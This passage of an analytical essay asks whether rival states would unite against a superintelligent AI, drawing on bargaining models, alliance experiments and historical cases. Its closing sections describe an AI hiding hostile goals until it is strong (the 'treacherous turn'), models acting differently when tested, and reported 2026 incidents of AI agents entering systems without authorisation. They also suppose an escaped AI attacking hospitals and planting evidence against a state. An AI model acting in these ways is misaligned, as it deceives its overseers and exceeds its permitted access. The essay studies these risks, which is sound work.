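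Powell showed that the same thing happens in many kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. In the example, what the rising state can secure increases by 110, from 250 − *c* to 360 − *c*. The surplus is 2*c*, the two states' combined cost of the war they would avoid.

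Even a cost of 60 prevents the war only if the declining state can get good terms. In Powell's version of the model, that state makes the offers and can keep everything its rival would not fight for. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands. At a cost of 60, the declining state would lose more from a war in the second year than it could expect to win, so the rising state could take all the oil from then on. The declining state would therefore get 100 from peace and 190 from fighting at once. If the rising state sets the terms, only a cost above 150 prevents the war.

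Fearon says that a state that starts a preventive war of this kind fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not expect the rival to attack. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in 1914, because Russia's army was growing quickly and a stronger Russia could have pushed Austria out of the Balkans. But he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Fear of decline makes a government readier to take risks, and a misjudgement may then lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to races to build superintelligence.

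The example also assumes that the AI remains equally dangerous for all five years. The danger discourages war by making an immediate attack costly for the declining state and by making the rising state's later threats less believable. Suppose both governments expect to defeat the AI within a year. A later war would then cost only 10 again, so the declining state could get no more than 150 from peace. Even if fighting now would cost it 60, it would expect 190 from war and would attack. Peace is possible only if the costs of fighting now and fighting later add up to at least 110. A common enemy that both sides expect to beat soon therefore does less to prevent war than one that will be around for years.

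The states could also limit the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to restrict its own new strength or give some of it away, because this can save it from being attacked. European powers used to do something similar when one that gained territory let the others take some as compensation. If the rising state in the example held its chance of winning to 0.7, the declining state would fight only if the cost of war were below 15. The AI that adds 40 to the cost would then prevent war, while two states without a common enemy would still fight. A shared danger combined with an agreement to limit new weapons can therefore keep the peace even when neither would be enough alone.

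The example leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. A state that does not attack its rival still has to pay for an army to deter it, year after year. Powell notes that a government may prefer to fight if deterrence would cost more in the long run than trying to eliminate the threat. A machine enemy could make war between rivals either less or more likely. Each government would need its border troops elsewhere, which is a good reason for a truce if it can trust its neighbour. If it can't, the same need could make a quick war against the neighbour look attractive.

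### Who pays for the common defence?

The common-enemy argument expects rivals to deal with the enemy as well as stop fighting each other, but each would like the other to pay for the defence. Suppose that a defence against the AI costs 60 and saves each of two states an expected loss of 40. Together they would save 80, so the defence is worth building, but neither state would build it alone. If the danger doubles, so that each stands to lose 80, either state would do better to pay for the whole defence than to go without it. Someone is then more likely to pay, but each government may still wait for the other to do so first.

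In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser expected the largest ally to contribute more than its share, because it has the most to lose, and found that larger NATO members did tend to spend a greater proportion of their national income on defence. Rivals have a further reason to hold back, because a state that lost half its army fighting an AI would be vulnerable to a neighbour that kept its army at home. An AI capable of bargaining might also offer that neighbour a separate deal.

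How much states are tempted to leave defence to others depends on the kind of defence needed. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in 1983 with the example of a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a neighbour's high wall can't make up for a low one. Preventing a loss of control over AI is a similar problem, because a single careless developer could cause it. Each state then has a reason to be as careful as the least careful of the others, but little reason to be more careful than that, and it may take no precautions if it expects a rival to be reckless. In a war against an AI that had already escaped, states would be more tempted to leave the effort to others.

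*War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, by the economists Johannes Münster and Klaas Staal (2011), reaches a more surprising conclusion about free-riding. It models several equal groups whose members can spend their limited resources on working, fighting other groups or fighting people in their own group. Each group first decides how much its members must put into the outside war. The members then divide what they have left between work and fighting each other. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and fighting determines how large a share each group and each person gets.

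In this model, an outside war leaves people with fewer resources to use against each other. Because people produce little, an extra hour of work also raises output by a larger proportion, so working becomes more attractive than trying to seize a bigger share. Münster and Staal prove that the groups will always fight outsiders enough to stop all fighting inside them.

This kind of peace can consume a large share of people's resources. Take two groups of two people each, with output proportional to the work they do. If taking things from one's partner is fairly easy, and taking them from the other group is harder, everyone in the model devotes half of their resources to the outside war. If taking from one's partner becomes twice as easy, the share rises to three-quarters. There is still no fighting inside either group, but the four people now produce only a quarter of what they could have produced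 in complete peace.

Members usually gain nothing by leaving the outside war to others. The war reduces output, and everybody shares the loss. Someone who avoids the fighting ends up doing more work, which benefits everyone else too. This holds even if nobody can force members to contribute, unless they can take from each other extremely easily, in which case they save their strength for the fight at home. Nobody can force states to contribute either, so how well this result applies to them depends on how much they could gain by attacking one another.

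The enemy in the model also differs from a superintelligence. It is another group of the same size, with a share of output worth seizing, and the groups choose to fight it. Münster and Staal wanted to explain why leaders sometimes start wars abroad to avoid trouble at home, and no leader would choose to fight a superintelligence for that purpose.

*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, by Münster, presents a related model that is closer to the case of a threat nobody chose. In this model, people devote less to fighting inside their group when the contest between groups becomes more decisive, which roughly means that the side that makes the greater effort gains more by it. This suggests that a powerful enemy will unite people only while their efforts can still affect the result. Once an AI is so strong that nothing they do makes much difference, they may gain more by using their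 resources to fight each other. Stein's review reached a similar conclusion about groups in general.

### Allies who must divide the winnings

Economists have also tested what happens when allies know that they will have to share the prize if they win. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, had 282 students in Munich play a three-player game. Two allies competed with a third player for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each player decided how many tokens to spend on the contest, and the allies' chance of winning was their combined share of all the tokens spent. If they won, each ally chose between splitting the prize and fighting the other for all of it in a second contest. Either ally could usually start this fight alone. The students played 24 rounds, with new partners and opponents drawn at random.

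Players who cared only about money would never fight their ally. Splitting the 450-token prize evenly gives each of them 225 tokens. In a fight, each should spend 112.5 tokens for an even chance of winning the whole prize, which leaves 112.5 on average. If the allies expect to split the prize, the theory predicts that together they will spend 50 tokens against the third player's 100 and win one time in three. If they were certain to fight each other afterwards, victory would be worth less to them because the fight would use up part of the prize. They would then spend only 18 tokens against 72 and win one time in five.

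In practice, some students turned on their allies in about one in nine of all the contests in the last twelve rounds, and in a larger proportion of those that the allies won. Those who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, far more than predicted, and were left with about 60 instead of the 225 they could have had by splitting.

In one version of the game, a peaceful split gave one ally, chosen at random, 70 per cent of the prize and the other 30 per cent. The smaller share was still worth 135 tokens, more than either ally could expect from a fight. But allies were more likely to fight than when the split was equal. They also expected this, and spent less against the third player.

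In another version, the allies had to announce in advance whether they meant to split the prize or fight over it. Most promised to split it, but Ke and colleagues found no reduction in fighting. Allies were more likely to fight each other if one had contributed much more than the other to the victory. When they did fight, they spent about a third of a token more for every token of difference between their contributions. In an earlier experiment by the same team, winning allies had to fight each other, and they too put less effort into the joint contest.

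These results support the worry that a quarrel over the peace can weaken an alliance while the war is still going on. In some ways the allies faced harsher conditions than governments do, since they could not negotiate a fairer division or make binding promises. But the stakes were much lower, because a student who lost the second contest lost only a few euros, while a state that loses a war may cease to exist.

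The prize would also differ, because defeating a superintelligence would mainly bring survival, which two states can both enjoy without taking it from each other. Allies should be less inclined to hold back than the students were, but they would still have to settle who controlled the remaining computing centres and the knowledge of how to build another such machine. An ally that expected to end the war much weaker than its partner would be in the same position as the declining state with the oilfield, and could have good reason to keep some of its forces in reserve.

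## What have rival states done when they shared an enemy or a danger?

In theory, a shared threat widens the range of deals that rivals would accept, but they may still fail to make one or to keep it. Rival governments have many times faced a common enemy, such as Nazi Germany, or a shared danger, such as a disease. Whether these cases support the claim about superintelligence depends on which hostilities the rivals gave up, which they continued, and what they did once the threat had passed.

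### Alliances against a common enemy

In early 1940, British and French planners were studying how to bomb the Soviet oilfields at Baku, because Stalin was supplying Hitler with fuel. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Winston Churchill, a lifelong enemy of Bolshevism, promised Stalin help the same evening. The United States entered the war in December and completed what Churchill called the Grand Alliance.

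While Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting Germany, they stopped preparing to fight each other. British and Soviet troops occupied Iran together to open a supply route, and the United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion worth of trucks, food and other goods. But Soviet agents went on stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project, which Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to hide from Stalin. When Poles in Warsaw rose against the Germans in August 1944, Stalin refused for weeks to let Western aircraft supplying them land on Soviet airfields. The fighters were loyal to the Polish government in exile in London, and he wanted a different government in Poland.

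Two weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945, Churchill's planners gave him a study of a surprise attack on the Soviet army, called Operation Unthinkable. They doubted it would succeed. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and a year later the United States, Britain and ten other countries founded NATO. The former allies never fought a full-scale war with each other, but exhaustion and then nuclear weapons explain this at least as well as wartime friendship does.

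Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists and Mao Zedong's Communists had been fighting a civil war in China since 1927. Chiang wanted to destroy the Communists before he dealt with Japan, until two of his generals kidnapped him in December 1936 to change his mind. After Japan launched a full invasion the following summer, the two parties formed a united front, and the Communist troops nominally joined the national army.

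The Nationalists and Communists still killed each other during this alliance. In October 1940, Communist troops defeated a larger Nationalist force in Jiangsu province. The following January, Nationalist troops surrounded about 9,000 soldiers of the Communist-led New Fourth Army in the mountains of southern Anhui and killed or captured most of them. Neither party formally ended the alliance. Chiang reportedly called the Japanese a disease of the skin and the Communists a disease of the heart. He kept several hundred thousand soldiers away from the Japanese front to blockade Mao's base in the north-west.

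In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler (2019) model allies who distrust each other and expect them to put more into the common fight than friends would. The Grand Alliance fits this reasonably well, since the Soviet and Western armies drove into Germany partly to settle who would hold which territory afterwards. Chiang did the opposite in the war against Japan. Geography may be one reason. Stalin's soldiers and Roosevelt's did not meet until April 1945, on the river Elbe, while the two Chinese parties were recruiting and taxing in the same countryside. Either party could take the villages that the Japanese could not hold, and the Communists took a great many. Their party had about 40,000 members in 1937 and claimed 1.2 million by 1945.

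After Japan surrendered, Chiang and Mao met for talks and signed an agreement in October 1945. By the following summer, they were at war across the country. This is a difficult case for the common-enemy argument because it meets most of the conditions in Stein's review. The two parties belonged to one nation, Japan threatened both, and they had some hope of outlasting it together, but each expected to have to fight the other in the end.

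The United States and Communist China were enemies too, and had fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. By the early 1960s both were also on bad terms with the Soviet Union, but this did not bring them together. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about Soviet or American action against China's nuclear programme. The United States still wanted its main enemy's help against a weaker one. It and China drew closer only after Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a river island in March 1969 and Mao began to fear a Soviet attack. Nixon went to Beijing in 1972.

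The two countries then stopped treating each other as military opponents. The United States withdrew its troops from Taiwan and ended its defence treaty with the island, and by the 1980s American listening posts in western China were tracking Soviet missile tests. But the two countries gave up little else. China kept supplying North Vietnam's war against the United States, and the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the quarrel over the island became dangerous again. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. No war followed, and trade between China and the United States kept growing.

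Victorious allies sometimes fall out and then reconcile. In January 1815, with Napoleon in exile on Elba, Britain and Austria quarreled with Russia and Prussia over Poland and Saxony, and signed a secret treaty against them with France, the country all four had just defeated. Two months later Napoleon returned to France, and the allies reunited to beat him at Waterloo. *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (The American Interest, 2014) points out that they did not then go back to their old rivalries, though they might have. They renewed their alliance, met at congresses to settle disputes, and admitted France as an equal in 1818. No two great powers in Europe fought each other until the Crimean War in the 1850s. All these governments still feared revolution, so in a sense the danger that had united them had not passed.

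### How often does a common enemy make friends?

Four alliances can't show what usually happens, so some researchers have counted many cases. Many of them start from structural balance, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider in 1946. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each friendly relationship has the value +1 and each hostile one −1. A triangle of relationships among three parties is balanced if the product of its three values is positive, and the theory predicts that a balanced triangle will last.

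In 1965 the United States, China and the Soviet Union were all hostile to one another. If friendship counts as +1 and hostility as −1, the three relationships multiplied to −1, so the triangle was unbalanced. By 1975 the United States and China were friendly and both still opposed the Soviet Union, which gives (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1, a balanced triangle. If every country has a relationship with every other, complete balance is possible only when all of them are friends or the world splits into two hostile blocs.

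A war of all humankind against a machine would be perfectly balanced, with all the people in one bloc, but so would a war in which half the world's governments sided with the machine. Vaccario and colleagues say that balance means consistency and can coexist with persistent conflict.

One review finds good evidence for balance in single triangles of three states, but much weaker evidence for balance in whole systems, where the result depends on how researchers measure balance. Patrick Doreian and Andrej Mrvar found that imbalance in the relations between countries increased dramatically from 1946 to 1999, according to *Defensive Alliances in Signed Networks* (2023).

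*What is the enemy of my enemy?* (2007), by the political scientist Zeev Maoz and three colleagues, is the most direct test of the old saying. It used records of alliances and conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. If a common enemy made friends, states with the same enemies should have allied and not fought each other. The study found that states sharing both enemies and allies were unusually likely to be allies and enemies of each other at the same time. Conflict was more likely where these contradictory relationships occurred. They were more common between neighbours, states of similar strength and long-standing rivals, and less common between democracies, close trading partners and members of the same international organisations.

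The finding counts against the idea that a common enemy is usually enough to keep the peace. It does not show that sharing an enemy causes states to fight, because states with the same enemies are often in the same region and want the same things, which gives them reasons to quarrel as well as to ally.

Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018), in *Triangulating War*, covered the same 186 years and reached a more hopeful result. They examined 687,227 observations, each of one pair of states in one year, and asked which pairs were in a militarised dispute, meaning that at least one state threatened, displayed or used force. Two states of the same type, such as two democracies, very rarely fought each other when both were in a dispute with a state of the other type. Campbell and colleagues' explanation is that a state that attacks its enemy's enemy splits its own forces and weakens a useful partner.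 They argue that this is also why democracies seldom fight one another.

The effect of sharing an enemy depended heavily on the type of government. When the study counted common enemies of any kind, the effect was only just distinguishable from zero. Partners usually have similar governments, and the study mentions the wartime alliance between Stalin and the democracies as an exception. The United States and China would be another. Because the study counts disputes in progress in the same year, it supports only a narrow version of the common-enemy argument, that states seldom attack a partner in the middle of a fight. A common ally may do more for peace. The Conversation's *Peace dividends of military alliances go farther than you'd think* reports that countries with an ally in common are less likely to fight each other, and that among neighbours the effect extends to allies of allies.

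### When rivals fail to unite

All these studies start with states that already have an enemy in common. Often the harder task is to recognise the enemy in time and act together. Many political scientists have thought that states do this almost automatically: when one state grows strong enough to dominate the rest, the others balance against it by building up their own forces or forming alliances. Modern European history supports this view, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Christopher Layne, an American scholar of grand strategy, calls it a "seemingly ironclad rule" that states seeking to dominate the whole system provoke such resistance and lose.

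Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, objected that nearly all the evidence for this rule came from Europe. They collected eight studies of other places and periods, including the ancient Middle East, India, China and the Americas before and after Columbus, and concluded that much of the conventional wisdom did not hold in these cases. Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, and Rome the Mediterranean, although each had started out weaker than its victims combined.

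In China's Warring States period, rival kingdoms repeatedly failed to stay united against a shared enemy. By about 300 BC, seven large kingdoms remained, and the westernmost, Qin, was the most dangerous. The other six formed several coalitions against it, but every one fell apart. Qin's ministers split them by offering some members separate deals, a tactic scholars now call a wedge strategy. According to the historian Sima Qian, the Qin minister Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about 400 metres) if he broke with his ally Qi. The king did so, but when his envoy came for the land, Zhang Yi told him that the offer had been six *li*. Enraged, Chu attacked Qin without its ally and lost. By 221 BC, Qin had conquered all six rival kingdoms.

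Rivals can also see a conqueror's advance as an opportunity. When Hitler took the border regions of Czechoslovakia in October 1938, Poland seized the district of Teschen, which it had disputed with Czechoslovakia for almost twenty years. Stalin, whom Hitler had described for years as his greatest enemy, then agreed to divide Poland with him. Germany invaded Poland eleven months after the seizure of Teschen.

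The Polish and Soviet leaders knew Hitler was dangerous, but each thought a neighbour was the more urgent problem or that somebody else would have to fight first. A superintelligence that could bargain could exploit such thinking without inventing new methods.

### The atomic bomb

Those who hope for cooperation on AI usually look to shared dangers, and Hinton cites nuclear weapons as the precedent. The first attempt to control them jointly failed. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in the production of nuclear energy, starting with the uranium. It would inspect all countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Once this system was working, the United States would give up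 its bombs.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, then discuss inspection. The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

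The American and Soviet governments both said that atomic war would be a catastrophe, but each proposed an order of steps that would have left the other side exposed if the deal broke down. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and open its territory while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their bombs with no way to check what Stalin was building. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in 1945 and did not intend to remain the weaker party. Historians disagree about whether either government expected the other to accept its plan.

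Agreement on nuclear weapons became possible after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link and, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and agreed in 1972 to the first limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them.

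These agreements required much less than Baruch had proposed, and no country had to give up the bomb. The Soviet Union was catching up, so a limit would no longer keep it in second place, and it and the United States could count each other's missile silos by satellite, without sending inspectors. The 1968 treaty also suited them both because it kept other states from acquiring the bomb.

The rivalry continued throughout. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded arms. The number of warheads in the world kept rising, to around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It fell steeply only when the Cold War was ending, and is now roughly 12,000. As relations between Washington and Moscow worsened again, the treaties lapsed one after another. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range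 weapons, expired in February 2026.

Like advanced AI, the nuclear bomb endangers everyone and gives power to whoever has it. Governments agreed to reduce the danger, but only after the weaker side had built its own bomb and both sides had been badly frightened.

### Ceasefires in a pandemic

On 23 March 2020, twelve days after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire. The virus threatened all sides, and fighting made it harder to treat the sick. *Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least 171 states had supported the appeal by June.

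The UN Security Council took 100 days to endorse the Secretary-General's call for a global ceasefire during the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly because the United States and China were quarrelling over the World Health Organization. President Trump accused the organisation of helping China hide the outbreak, and his diplomats would not accept a resolution that mentioned it, while China insisted on a mention. In May the Americans rejected a compromise that referred only to the UN's specialised health agencies. Resolution 2532, which the Council passed unanimously on 1 July, left the organisation out and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Neither government had objected to stopping other countries' wars, but they were blaming each other for the disease, and the first wave of ceasefires had ended by the time they agreed on a text.

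The appeal seemed to work at first. *Ceasefires in the Time of COVID-19* (Rustad, Sagård and colleagues, 2020), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, counted ceasefires in more than twelve countries in under four weeks. Over the first year, Wise and colleagues recorded 25 ceasefires in 17 countries. Only six involved more than one side, and only 12 mentioned Covid-19 at all. Several continued earlier truces or came out of talks that had begun before the pandemic. The total also isn't obviously high compared with a normal year. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, or nearly 70 a year, although the counting rules differed.

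Many of the armed groups feared that their opponents would take advantage of a pause. A separatist movement in Thailand promised to stop fighting only as long as government forces did not attack it. In Cameroon, one separatist council supported Guterres's appeal but refused to declare a ceasefire because it expected the government to use the crisis to attack. Communist rebels in the Philippines resumed fighting after 26 days. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition announced a two-week truce, but the Houthis rejected it.

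*COVID-19 and armed conflict* (Ide, 2020) compared nine countries over the first half of 2020. Fighting declined for a time in Afghanistan, Colombia, Thailand and Yemen. It increased in India, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan and the Philippines, where governments or rebels exploited a weakened state or the lack of outside attention. The declines had more to do with strategy than with solidarity. Lockdowns made it hard to move troops and supplies, and armed groups wanted to look responsible. According to the University of Melbourne's *Coronavirus escalated armed conflicts in several war-torn countries*, the Taliban in Afghanistan and the ELN rebels in Colombia reduced their attacks and used the crisis to recruit people it had made poorer.

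Other researchers disagree about individual countries. *The Impact of Armed Conflict on the Epidemiological Situation of COVID-19* reports that fighting in Yemen intensified in the early months of the pandemic. Mehrl and Thurner (2020) found no effect on armed conflict worldwide, but less fighting in Southeast Asia and the Caucasus and more in the Middle East, where lockdowns made it worse. Their article appeared in August, before Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a six-week war in the Caucasus that began at the end of September and killed several thousand soldiers. ACLED, an organisation that records violent events, reports in *A Year of COVID-19* (2021) that the total number of these events was lower in 2020 than in 2019, but that political violence rose in more countries than it fell.

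PeaceRep's *Final Update to the Ceasefires in a Time of Covid-19 Tracker* (2022) concludes that armed conflict is "impervious to even the most intense shocks". That is too strong, because the pandemic was not a very intense shock to the people who decided on these wars. It killed mainly the old, and ignoring it did not make a commander lose his war. If a truce had clearly protected the fighters, more of them might have kept one.

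### The tsunami in Aceh and Sri Lanka

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. It killed around 170,000 people in the Indonesian province of Aceh and 35,000 in Sri Lanka. Separatists had been fighting the government for decades in both places.

Within eight months, the Free Aceh Movement and the Indonesian government signed a peace agreement in Helsinki. The rebels gave up their demand for independence and handed in their weapons, and the army withdrew most of its troops. A former rebel won the election for governor in 2006. The peace has lasted more than twenty years.

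Sri Lanka's government and the rebel Tamil Tigers were under a ceasefire when the 2004 tsunami struck. In June 2005 they agreed on a joint body to distribute aid, but a nationalist party left the governing coalition in protest, and the Supreme Court suspended key parts of the agreement. War resumed in 2006. In 2009 the army destroyed the Tigers in an offensive that may have killed 40,000 civilians, according to a UN panel.

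The same tsunami hit Aceh and Sri Lanka, so the different outcomes must be due mostly to the conflicts themselves. In Aceh, the army had badly weakened the rebels in an offensive that began in 2003, and in the days before the tsunami the two sides had agreed to talks mediated by the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari. The disaster brought in foreign aid workers and observers, and it gave both leaderships an honourable reason to compromise. In Sri Lanka, the Tigers had an army, a small navy and territory of their own. They wanted to control the aid in that territory, as a government would, and their opponents in Colombo were determined to prevent this, so the relief money became another source of conflict.

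The wave had come and gone within hours, and neither side could do anything more about it. Afterwards, both sides were grieving and had a great deal to rebuild. Having this in common can help people who are already close to peace, but it does not put them under the pressure of an approaching threat.

### Ozone and smallpox

In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes that states with very different views of the world have found ways to tackle shared threats, including the thinning ozone layer and infectious disease. These are the optimists' best examples, and both efforts succeeded during the Cold War.

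In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which both the United States and the Soviet Union joined. Every country in the world has since joined the treaty, and its members have phased out almost all of these gases. Scientists expect the layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

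The campaign against smallpox began in 1958, when the Soviet Union proposed it at a World Health Organization meeting in Minneapolis. An American, Donald Henderson, led the decisive effort from 1967, when the disease was still infecting at least ten million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the vaccinators finished their work there while the country was still at war with Ethiopia.

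Both problems had features that made them easier to solve. Only a few companies produced most of the ozone-destroying gases, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes to sell. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members soon set up a fund to cover poorer members' costs. Smallpox spread only between people, its rash was easy to recognise, and one cheap vaccination protected for years. In both cases, a country could do its part without becoming militarily weaker relative to its rivals.

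The Soviet Union gave the world smallpox vaccine, but it also worked on turning the disease into a weapon. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who defected to the United States, described in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) how it prepared smallpox for use as a weapon. Soviet planners saw an advantage in the eradication, because once countries stopped vaccinating, more of their people would be vulnerable. The Soviet government cooperated fully while smallpox was only a danger, but cheated once the virus offered an advantage over its rivals.

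### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the rivals cooperated against the threat and on little else. Stalin, Nixon and Mao all worked with governments they wanted to see weakened, and kept working against them elsewhere. The great powers did stop fighting or preparing to fight their partners while the emergency lasted, which is a considerable benefit if the alternative is world war. The worst failures occurred where cooperating meant giving the rival an advantage, as in wartime China, the talks on the Baruch Plan and the dispute over aid in Sri Lanka. Cooperation against ozone-destroying gases gave no rival such an advantage, and it has lasted.

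Cooperation also took time. The United States and China were both at odds with the Soviet Union for about a decade before they worked together against it, and the first test ban came seventeen years after the Baruch Plan. Both times, the rivals acted after a frightening crisis that they survived and had time to learn from. The first was a Sino-Soviet border battle, and the second was the Cuban missile crisis.

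Fewer than a dozen cases can't establish much more than this. The cases are famous, and people tend to remember the alliances that formed and forget the ones that never did. They also aren't independent, since the Second World War produced the Grand Alliance, the atomic bomb and the last round of the Chinese civil war. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers more dangerous since 1945, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace between former allies came from their alliance.

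The enemies were also human. Napoleon, Hitler and the Japanese generals needed soldiers, food and sleep, and their countries could surrender. None of them could have killed everybody, and none of their opponents thought they could. History records only shared threats that some people survived, because otherwise nobody would have been left to record them, and people might not survive a superintelligence.

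## Would people and governments see a superintelligent AI as a common enemy?

After June 1941, the British and Soviet governments were sure that Germany was attacking the Soviet Union, that it was their common enemy, and that they had a better chance of beating it together. To unite against an AI, governments would have to be about as sure of the same things. They would need to notice the threat in time, recognise it as hostile, believe that it endangered them all about equally, and expect a joint effort to succeed. Stein drew similar conditions from research on groups. It is doubtful that a superintelligence would meet any of them.

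### Noticing in time

Stalin had ignored months of warnings about the German attack. He survived the mistake because the Soviet Union could lose its western provinces and keep fighting. Governments that made a similar mistake about a superintelligence might not be able to recover.

An AI whose goals conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to hide this until it was strong enough to win. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) explains that if the system expects its developers to discover a trick and shut it down, its best plan is to cooperate and fake the goals they intended. Developers could then learn little from good behaviour in tests, because a safe system and a dangerous one would behave the same way. Rendall and colleagues note that today's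 leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

The best reason for optimism is that AI systems will probably be bad at deception before they are good at it. Researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people, and the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct what they had done. A few more incidents like these might alarm governments while AI systems are still weak. But developers can correct only the deception they find, and training a system until they find no more may make it either honest or better at hiding. Experts disagree about whether people would detect a dangerous system before it was in charge.

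They also disagree about how much time there would be. Gloor thought AI might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a year, once it could improve its own design. He called this speculative and thought a rise over ten or twenty years was also plausible. The timing matters a great deal for the common-enemy argument because Cold War rivals took years, and a serious scare, to start cooperating. If an AI took power within months, rival governments would have to form an alliance much faster than that.

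There might also be no attack to notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society gradually, without any hostile AI or single great advance in what AI can do. Governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need their taxes, work and military service, and companies need them as employees and customers. If machines take over these roles, people lose much of their ability to make governments and companies serve them. Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a state that automates its army may frighten a neighbour that still relies on conscripts.

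*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, published the same year, classifies this as a danger with many contributing agents and no single defining event. In one pathway it describes, widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can no longer afford the basics. People would share this danger but have no common enemy, because nobody would have attacked them. Rival governments would also struggle to unite against it, since their rivalry would be one of its causes. A government that slowed down would fear losing to one that did not.

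*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a big assumption, because millions of people who lost their jobs would probably cause visible trouble long before they lost the power to do so. Past experience suggests that many of them would blame the government, the companies or foreigners.

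### Who got the blame in 2026

From July 2026, the press reported a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers entered companies' systems without authorisation and, in some cases, interfered with government websites. Their developers had not known. These incidents should have persuaded people that machines might become an enemy, if anything short of a catastrophe could.

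Much of the blame went to AI companies. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an unlikely coalition of Americans who want the law to hold these companies responsible when their systems go rogue. Lawsuits, official investigations and measures by individual states added to the pressure. Legal experts told McCabe that liability was clear in some cases, but that the courts had not fully tested how existing laws apply, especially where intent and knowledge are hard to prove.

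The public was suspicious of the companies too. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that 74 per cent of the 1,202 American adults in a Quinnipiac University poll, taken from 24 to 27 September, had little or no trust in AI company executives. In Britain, a public relations agency asked who should be responsible if a personal AI agent broke the law. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that 40 per cent chose the company that built the agent, 25 per cent the service it was using, and 18 per cent its owner. That survey concerned digital assistants rather than superintelligence, but it is consistent with the same suspicion of AI companies.

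Blaming the companies is reasonable, because nobody can sue or imprison a program, and a company can change how it trains and guards its systems. Blaming them also produced some unity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, on the American left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, both called for federal action. However, Sanders and Bannon already belong to the same country, and their common opponent was an industry, which Americans can regulate without making peace with another country.

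The best-known incidents involved models from American companies, and OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, so Americans had no obvious foreign government to accuse. Responsibility may be less clear in the next case. Suppose a model developed in California escapes and shuts down hospitals in Shanghai, and the American government truthfully says that nobody ordered it. Chinese officials would have no easy way to check, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. An AI could also plant evidence against a rival state to avoid blame.

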